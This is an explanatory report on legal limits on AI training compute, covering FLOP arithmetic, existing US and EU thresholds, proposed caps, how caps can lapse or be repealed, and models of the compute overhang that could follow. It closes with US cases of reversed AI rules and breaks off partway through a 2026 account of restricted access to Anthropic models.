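# How limits on AI training compute can lapse or be reversed

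## What a training-compute cap is and how one can end

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one AI model. A model acquires its abilities during training, when software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its outputs fit a large body of data. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. Training runs on specialised chips that someone must buy, house and power, so a regulator can estimate the size of a training run before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict the abilities it will produce. This is the main reason people who want to slow AI development often express the limit in units of computation.

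A cap would be a law or a treaty, and either can end. A sudden end matters particularly because developers may by then have the chips and money for a training run far larger than the cap allowed. Researchers call this gap a compute overhang.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of operations that a chip performs each second. Press reports often write "FLOPs" for the total, which can be confused with FLOP/s.

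To estimate a training run, multiply the number of chips by the peak rate of each, by the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice, and by the number of seconds. Take a million chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of the peak. A hundred days contain 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, which gives

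10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

The same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about seven hours, 10^26 in just under three days and 10^27 in about a month. Leading frontier models were trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Legal texts tend to count "integer or floating-point operations" together. Chips can do some training calculations with whole numbers, so developers could easily avoid a rule that counted only floating-point operations.

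### Caps, thresholds and the law in late 2026

A cap forbids training above a stated number of FLOP. A compute threshold is also set at a number of FLOP, but a developer who crosses it may keep training and only takes on duties, such as testing the model or reporting to an authority. The same number can be used for either kind of rule, as 10^25 currently is in Washington, so readers cannot tell from the number alone which kind is being discussed.

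Existing laws set compute thresholds rather than caps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, though it may try to rebut the presumption. The provision does not limit how much compute the developer may use. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both use that definition to impose disclosure and incident-reporting duties. California's total also includes later fine-tuning. At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 used 10^26 operations as the threshold for a reporting duty until President Trump revoked the order in January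 2025.

Federal bills have mostly followed the same pattern. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered models, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

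The 10^25 figure came into dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had circulated a draft federal safety bill among members of Congress, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it in an October post. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the draft treats every model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier system and would eventually cover far smaller companies. He criticized the threshold again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes does not name the bill he meant, but it was probably the Anthropic draft. He argued that a threshold at about a hundredth of the leading models' training compute would impose fixed costs on small developers that large ones could absorb more easily.

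That objection is stronger against the FLOP threshold alone than against Anthropic's whole scheme. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps those conditions, it will not cover a start-up below both amounts, regardless of its FLOP count. The draft sets a threshold either way, and its strongest provision would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

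Powers to block a model also differ from a cap, because they depend on the danger of a particular system and are usually used once it exists. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting another such power in September, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. Washington has already intervened in this way at least once, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A developer under such an order can still train models, and so can still learn how to build larger ones.

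As of early December 2026, no country is known to have a binding cap in force. The evidence is strongest for the United States. CNA noted that Congress had not passed any federal AI law as of mid-October, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), dated 1 December, surveys Congress and describes bills still under revision but no enacted limit on training. For other governments, especially China's, the absence of a published cap is weaker evidence that none exists, because a state can restrict its own companies without passing a public law.

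### Proposals for a true cap

The proposals that would forbid training outright differ by a factor of a thousand in where they draw the line:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar: no training at or above 10^25 operations until a new federal department is ready to regulate it.
- The draft international agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley: a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.
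- *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre: a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training, with a second limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model may run.

Leading models are at about 10^27, so Aguirre's ceiling would hold the largest training runs at roughly their current size. The two lower figures would forbid runs of a size that developers have already carried out, so a large overhang would exist from the first day, even without any new chips. The million-chip cluster described above could reach MIRI's limit in about 42 minutes.

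Of the proposed caps, only the Sanders–Casar proposal is before a legislature. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. The compute figure of 10^25 applies to the pause. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. Until then, the department's secretary would adjust the compute figure every year without a vote in Congress, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not allow for its threshold.

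Its prospects are poor for now. Both versions are in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause at the top of the agenda "on day 1" of the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold both chambers. But the president could veto a pause, and The Standard notes that his Executive Order 14409 rules out even mandatory licensing of new models. The frontier bill that Lau and colleagues report is under active revision, the FRONTIER Act, covers audits, disclosure and incident reports.

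### How a ceiling can disappear

Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI strategy, calls the sudden disappearance of a cap on training compute "plausible but far from inevitable". His *Cruxes for overhang*, published by the research group AI Impacts, lists the ways it could happen.

If the law that sets a cap includes a sunset clause, the cap expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. To renew it, supporters have to assemble a majority a second time, and opponents can end the cap just by delaying the vote past that date.

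The law that sets a cap may name an event or finding that lifts it, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. Much then depends on who decides whether that condition has been met.

The government may also repeal the cap. Stein-Perlman suggests this could happen if attitudes towards AI's risks and benefits, or towards the cap's effects, change. It could also happen if a rival alarms the government into dropping the cap. He calls this a "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that persuaded many Americans that their country had fallen behind. The difficulty of repeal depends on the legal instrument. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing an act of Congress normally requires both chambers and the president.

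Finally, another part of the government may reverse the policy, most likely a court that finds it illegal. A court can end the cap even if the legislature and the president both still want it, and the timing depends on litigants and judges.

Stein-Perlman's list includes both legal acts and motives, which can combine freely. A legislature that has grown sceptical of the danger may let a cap expire without voting to repeal it. An official worried about a foreign competitor may be lenient in deciding whether a condition has been met. Two other possibilities should be added to the list. A state can withdraw from a treaty, which works much like repeal except that the other parties must then decide whether to stay bound. A government can also raise the cap. If a secretary moved it from 10^25 to 10^28, the statute would remain in force but restrain almost nobody.

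According to AI Impacts, whether this kind of ending is sudden depends on the policy's effects, what happens outside its reach, and how far apart countries are in AI capability. Stein-Perlman advises anyone designing a cap to think beforehand about when it will end and what will follow. He would prefer safety audits of training runs, or a cap that rises gradually, to one that holds for a while and then ends all at once.

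### Evasion and obsolescence

A cap can also fail while it remains law, if developers evade it by hiding a training run or moving to a country where the rule does not apply. AI Impacts treats evasion as a separate question from reversal because it depends on the scope of the rule, the details of enforcement, and how well inspectors can detect a large run. The level of the cap also matters a good deal. Runs above 10^26 FLOP need so many chips that few organisations could attempt one, while monitoring every run above 10^20 FLOP would cover a vast number of ordinary projects. Any fixed cap gets harder to police as the world's stock of chips grows, although monitoring methods may improve too.

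The two kinds of failure reinforce each other. If a national cap drives developers abroad, or lets foreign developers overtake domestic ones, its opponents gain an argument for repeal. Stein-Perlman thinks a very strict American rule could quickly make American developers irrelevant unless it applied worldwide or the government soon reversed it. He says he mostly does not know whether the United States could restrict training by foreign companies or stop its own from leaving.

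A cap can become obsolete without anyone breaking it, because better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for this gain. Suppose, for illustration, that such improvements halved the FLOP needed for a given level of capability every year. After three years, a legal training run of 10^25 FLOP would match one that had originally required 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The cap would still be in force, but models trained within it would be well past the capability level its drafters meant to prevent.

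Stein-Perlman doubts that a cap would hasten this by pushing researchers from larger runs into better algorithms. He argues that staff do not switch easily between the two kinds of work, that a lack of money was not what held algorithmic research back, and that some improvements only appear, or only help, at larger scale. He offers these as guesses, and no country has yet imposed a cap that could test them.

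As the price of a FLOP falls, however, more companies can afford to reach a fixed ceiling, so the rule binds more of them and more people oppose it. Sacks's complaint about the 10^25 threshold is an early example. A fixed cap can therefore become less protective and more burdensome at the same time, and both changes make repeal easier to argue for.

### Why the evidence comes from other fields

No cap is in force, so there is no record of one ending, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere. AI Impacts suggests asking how often governments have suddenly reversed similar policies. Stein-Perlman says a great analogue would be a technology with an input that, like training compute, grew steadily until something outside the field forced a pause, but he doubts that history contains one.

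That doubt mostly concerns what happens to the technology after a limit ends, especially whether developers would catch up to where they would otherwise have been. The lack of a growing input seriously weakens a historical case as evidence on that question, but it matters much less for the legal question. A sunset clause works the same way whether the law restricts rifles or training runs, and courts ask whether an agency has exceeded its powers for health measures and AI rules alike. Arms control treaties, a public-health order and a voluntary halt in biology can all show who had to act for a limit to end, how much warning there was, and what replaced it.

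We can't estimate from these past limits how likely a compute cap is to end in any of these ways. People study them because they ended, so they don't show how many other limits quietly lasted. The parties also differ, since nuclear treaties bind states, which own the weapons, while a compute cap would mainly bind private companies with investors and revenue at stake. AI also changes quickly enough that the largest training run a cap permits could look small within a year or two.

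## What happens to AI training when a cap ends suddenly

While a cap limits the size of single training runs, companies can keep buying chips to serve customers, run small experiments and do work unrelated to frontier models. When the cap ends, they can move those chips to large training runs. How much the compute used in the largest runs then jumps depends on how many chips companies have added by that point, and on how many of those chips developers can use together in one run.

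### How the overhang builds up

The training runs that produce released models use a small part of a developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that these runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their totals when they listed in Hong Kong. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI. If both OpenAI shares held in the same year, final training runs took about a twentieth of the company's compute.

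A cap on single training runs would leave most other AI chips in use and allow their number to grow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips sold roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of it. Much of the rest is used to choose advertisements and posts for social media feeds, generate images, or run smaller companies' models. A few proposals would also retire training chips, but an ordinary cap would not restrict any of these uses.

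OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier for the million-chip cluster, half of that fleet could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, 300 times the ceiling in the Sanders–Casar bill.

Moving chips to training, however, means taking them away from other work. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that this "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company needed them for customers and experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although no law required it to. Because its fleet kept growing, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* warned that scaling "could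 come back with a vengeance". Developers can evidently build up an overhang without any cap, by finding better uses for their chips, and they may be slow to use it up for the same reason.

### Two models of the restart, and a formula

AI Impacts published two simplified models of what happens when developers resume larger runs. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer released from a cap quickly returns to where it would have been without the cap. In the resumption model, growth restarts from the capped level at the old rate, so a three-year cap leaves developers permanently three years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two but does not know where.

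One formula covers both models and everything between them. Suppose that without a cap the largest training run would have grown by a factor g each year, and that the cap holds it flat for T years. The jump when the cap ends is

jump = g^(kT),

where k is the share of the missed growth, counted in years, that developers recover at once. Full catch-up is k = 1 and resumption at the old rate is k = 0. For illustration, take g = 5 and T = 3. Full catch-up then gives 5^3 = 125, so the largest run becomes 125 times as big. With k = 0.5 the jump is 5^1.5, or about 11 times. With k = 0 there is no jump at all.

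The newest estimate happens to match the illustrative g. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Past growth may overstate future growth, though. Part of it came from longer runs, which have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of around nine months by about 2027. Without that contribution, and with nothing in its place, g would fall to about 3.6. Because the formula raises g to a power, these differences matter a good deal over three years:

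| Yearly growth without a cap (g) | Jump at k = 0.5 | Jump at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | about 7 times | about 46 times |
| 4 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 5 | about 11 times | 125 times |
| 6 | about 15 times | 216 times |

The formula assumes a cap set at the size of the largest existing run. A lower cap adds a second factor. If leading runs are at 10^27 FLOP and the law limits everyone to 10^25, developers can first return to 10^27, a hundredfold increase, before any catch-up begins. With k = 0.5, the total increase after three years would be about 1,100 times.

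Nobody has measured k, but it can be roughly estimated from the inputs that would keep growing during the cap. In Epoch AI's figures, the fivefold yearly growth comes from training costs, which have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar, which has grown by a factor of about 1.49. If developers resumed after three years with the same budgets as before, they would gain only from the cheaper chips, by a factor of 3.3, which gives k ≈ 0.25. If chip fleets instead kept tripling every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, and developers gave training the same share as before, the factor would be 27 and k about 0.68.

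A sunset clause may produce a larger immediate jump in training compute than an unexpected repeal, provided investors believe the legislature will let the cap lapse. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. A company that knows when a cap will expire can order buildings and chips in advance, while one surprised by a court ruling has only the hardware it already runs.

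### Better algorithms under a cap

The formula counts only FLOP, so it leaves out the effective compute that better algorithms add while a cap is in force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in notable frontier runs at about 4.5 times a year for raw compute and more than 10 times a year for effective compute from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This implies that better algorithms multiply effective compute by at least 2.2 each year. Another common estimate is a factor of three. At that rate, a run at the cap would have 27 times as much effective compute after three years, and an elevenfold jump in FLOP when the cap ends would bring the total to about 300 times the original.

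Only the last factor of 11 would arrive suddenly. Most of the algorithmic gains would come during the cap, in models that developers could legally train and sell, and regulators would have advance warning of them. The exception is any improvement that works only at large scale, since its benefits would appear after the cap ended.

Researchers need computers to test new algorithms, so a strict enough cap could slow this progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, tried to measure how strict it would have to be. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. He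 then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a given limit.

Even a severe limit would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations, whether it capped total compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, or capped hardware at the speed of eight H100s. The transformer, the design behind almost every current language model, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of experiments on a single machine with eight chips. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is 25,000 times as high. Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model.

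Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The caps he tested were tighter than most legislative proposals, since they limited all the compute a researcher used on a project. A developer under a cap on single runs could do any number of experiments below that cap.

But the study probably understates how much compute the innovations required. Published papers leave out failed experiments, and a method that works on a small model may need compute-intensive tests before anyone trusts it in a large one. Barnett could not include private research at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he did not cover the later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues, the median for such an innovation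 will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap on total research compute at that level might then slow progress.

On the other hand, researchers short of compute would use it more carefully. Barnett thinks strong caps could push them towards methods that need less compute both to develop and to use, but Stein-Perlman doubts this. If Barnett is right, some of those methods might also work well at larger scale, and models trained after the cap ends would then benefit from both the methods and the extra compute. There is no direct evidence on this yet.

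### The argument that pauses backfire

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that an overhang makes a pause worse than no pause. She observed that most pause proposals leave chip research alone, since the same chips are used for video games and scientific computing. If performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement for training at once. Belrose expected a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in capabilities, perhaps a "fast takeoff" in which one or a few systems pull far ahead of everything else.

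Belrose granted that a gradual phase-out would reduce the problem, but said it would not remove it, because the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without the pause. She also doubted that governments would manage a careful phase-out, given how political the decision to lift a pause would become.

Chips have improved faster than she assumed. At Epoch AI's current rate of 49% a year, they would improve by a factor of about 54 in ten years. Over a three-year cap, though, cheaper chips would give only the factor of 3.3 worked out above. To approach 125, developers would have to spend far more on training than before the cap, and most replies to Belrose dispute that they could do so quickly.

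*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce investment in chip design, chip factories, research and supporting software, and that fewer people would enter the field. It adds that much of this work has to happen in sequence. If a developer needs one result before it can start on the next, using up the overhang could take nearly as long as ordinary progress would have. The essay says the 2023 shortage of AI chips seemed to be strong evidence that several bottlenecks hold developers back at once.

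Stein-Perlman adds that progress in AI leads to more progress, because new models bring in revenue, attract investors and recruits, produce useful data and speed up research. A capped developer loses some of each, so it falls behind in ways that extra chips will not fix. It also gets less practice with large training runs. He expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a developer that did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he can't say how much better. Companies value such preparation. OpenAI, for example, makes experimental "derisking runs" before it commits to a final one, according to Epoch AI. After a long cap, a company might have enough chips for a run a hundred times larger than its last and still waste much of the compute.

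These replies work best for a pause on all AI research and are much weaker for a cap on single training runs. Under such a cap, companies can still sell their existing models, and those sales pay for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. New models helped drive that growth, so a cap would remove some of it, but a business of that size would still buy hardware. Algorithm research would continue too. The narrower the cap, the more chips and better algorithms companies will have ready for a jump when it ends, which is a problem for legislators who choose a narrow cap because it seems more moderate.

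One small case from November 2026 fits a value of k between the extremes. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, but kept its smaller research projects going. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expected this research to make up some of the delay, but by no means all of it. His forecast is about a short, voluntary delay at one company, and the run has not begun.

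### The search for overhangs elsewhere

If interrupted progress commonly led to overhangs, they should show up in the history of other technologies. For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger went through several hundred graphs of technical progress, from a database with 135 entries on cost and production and from 21 case studies of sudden advances. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause imposed from outside while some important input kept improving, and then fast growth back towards the old trend.

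He found one partial match, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. After a jet-powered car took the record in 1963, speeds rose extremely fast for two years but never quite reached the pre-war trend, and then progress stopped again.

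Other possible examples fit poorly. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then returned almost exactly to its trend, but the cause was a hard technical step that needed three changes at once. The United States banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933, and factories improved a great deal in those years. Heninger could find no usable price data for drinks, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In a later comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, he allowed that the United States navy between the world wars might look somewhat similar, but he thought international politics explained the size of navies better than technology did.

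Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. He suggested that even a temporary ban drives away investors and students who had expected AI to be the next major technology, and that funding returns sooner than people do. He also questioned whether chips would keep improving on schedule, since AI is one of their main markets. Racing cars, by contrast, made up almost none of the demand for jet engines.

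His search is decent evidence that a full catch-up isn't the default, but weaker evidence that AI will show no jump. Few technologies have been banned and then freed, so several hundred graphs include only a handful of relevant cases. Graphs of cost and performance would also miss a surge in activity, such as the burst of nuclear tests after 1961. And few inputs have ever grown nearly as fast as training compute. If an input grows by 5% a year, three lost years amount to 16%, so even a complete catch-up would hardly show on a graph. A reader at AI Impacts raised a related objection, that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses.

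### Speed, safety and time gained

Belrose is concerned that an overhang could make AI capabilities jump suddenly, which matters even if they end up at the same level. Safety researchers learn by testing a method on one model, correcting the method, and using the well-tested model to help check the next. A sudden jump skips the models in between and leaves governments and auditors less time to adapt. Stein-Perlman thinks time is most valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have the strongest models to study and know better what the dangerous ones will look like. A cap that adds years early but removes months late could therefore do more harm than good.

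Belrose also argued that safety research stagnates during a pause because researchers can't study models stronger than those that already exist. In 2023, the strongest was GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable, so a cap adopted now would leave researchers with much better models to study than the pause she had in mind.

The opposing view is that a cap can gain society time even if dangerous systems arrive soon after it ends, for example if they would have arrived in two years and the cap holds them off for three. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* accepts for the sake of argument that safety research is most valuable when done on powerful models. It then compares the time developers need to use up the overhang with the time the same progress would have taken without a pause. The pause costs safety researchers time with powerful models only if the first period is much shorter than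 the second. Many people who worry about overhang already expect progress without a pause to take only a couple of years, so developers would have to use up the overhang within months for the loss to be serious.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models the period from when AI automates the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause, and quadrupling the compute used for research doubles the speed of research. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. When a pause ends in this model, capability continues from where it stopped and grows faster than before, but it doesn't jump.

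Gan's equations imply that a one-year pause at the start of the period would shorten the 18-month climb to about 11 months, so the climb would end five months later than without a pause. A two-year pause would shorten it to six and a half months, and it would end about a year later. Both pauses gain time, but much less than their own length. The two-year pause would also shorten the second half of the climb, where Gan assumes three quarters of the danger lies, from about three months to about six weeks. Whether this favours pausing depends on whether a year of extra preparation with weaker models is worth more than six weeks with the strongest ones.

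The faster climb is also a choice. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), shows that a developer who starts a year late can follow the original path at the original speed with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and can use the difference for safety research. A regulator still in charge at the end of a pause could require that, or raise the ceiling in steps. If the cap ends suddenly, each company decides for itself, and one that keeps to the old pace has to expect its competitors to go faster.

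## Repeal of the US rules built on a 10^26 threshold

The US government has based two AI policies, a reporting duty and an export control, on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it abandoned both between January and May 2025. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models without using a compute threshold, and it withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

### A reporting duty that ended with a signature

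President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company had to describe its current and planned training, its defences against theft and tampering, and who held the model's weights, the numbers set during training. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

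Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the order applied one of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a cluster that size would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. A company could therefore have to report its hardware well before it had trained a model above the threshold.

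Congress never voted on this duty. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry to prepare for national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Commerce explained that makers of military equipment were starting to use such models, so the government needed to know who was building them and how safe and secure they were. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, contrasted the act's Cold War purpose with an order driven by broader worries such as discrimination and lost jobs. That criticism fits the order as a whole better than the reporting duty, which dealt mostly with security. Commerce cited a power to collect information, and a president would probably need a different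 power to forbid training.

The 2024 proposal would have turned the interim arrangement into a standing regulation. Each quarter, a company would email Commerce about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned within six months, and any cluster above the hardware threshold. The company would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop. Commerce is not known to have issued a final version before the change of president.

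It is unclear whether any model ever triggered the reporting duty. Commerce estimated in the proposal that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and it said 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data estimated to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, after the order was revoked. No model released while the order was in force is therefore known to have exceeded the threshold. But the duty also covered planned and current training, and xAI almost certainly did much of Grok-3's training before the revocation, so it may well have owed a report. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to likely developers in January 2024, but it keeps the answers confidential.

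President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote, notice period or published evidence. Three days later, according to notes in the U.S. Code, he told officials to review every action taken under the order. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel the regulations that agencies have issued under it. If Commerce had finalised its reporting rule in 2024, the government would have had to repeal that rule separately.

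Companies had little reason to fight for or against the reporting duty. Commerce estimated that the paperwork would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies comes to about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Revoking the duty also didn't free companies to do larger training runs, because it had never limited their size. The revocation shows how quickly a president can act, but it is poor evidence of how hard companies would push if billions of dollars depended on the decision.

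Trump later partly reversed course. In June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes it as broader than Biden's order, which had not encouraged developers to share the models themselves. An earlier draft reportedly provided for up to 90 days of access, and the signed order provided for up to 30. Trump pulled the draft on 21 May over concerns about competition with Chinese models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A president could rewrite a compute cap in an executive order just as fast, and the cap's supporters would have no public stage at which to object.

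### An export rule that nobody enforced

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before he left office. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the aim was to deny adversaries the inputs for advanced AI and keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. It also controlled exports of model weights that developers kept private, if training had used more than 10^26 operations.

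Commerce published the AI diffusion rule as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, said in the press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. It also promised a replacement.

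Chip designers and cloud companies had lobbied against the rule for months, according to TechRound, a British technology news site. They warned that tight limits would push foreign customers towards Chinese suppliers. A few security specialists defended the rule. Nvidia was among the public critics, and Anthropic publicly supported the rule. It is hard to judge how much the lobbying mattered, because the new administration was already hostile to its predecessor's AI policy. The administration did keep some of the rule's aims. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, noted that the guidance issued alongside the announcement focused more narrowly on China.

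The formal rescission did not follow. In June 2025, an adviser to exporters said she would still tell companies "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). The bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. It withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post that connects the rule with the planned rescission.

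Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was legally a rule. A day short of a year after the press release, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had taken none of the required steps, and that the Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But it found that the order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

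Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it planned to use its discretion. GAO replied that the policy applied to every regulated company, was not part of a process that might still change it, and meant the rule's obligations had no practical effect. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that the bureau had not submitted the press release or said whether it would.

Seven weeks later, lawyers were still describing the Diffusion Rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. The department had left the rule without practical effect within four months, but had not completed its repeal after more than a year. The rule is the closest parallel to a cap that remains in law but no longer works.

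### Eighteen days of restricted access

The restriction on Anthropic took a third legal form, a letter to one company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards for public use. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

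The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

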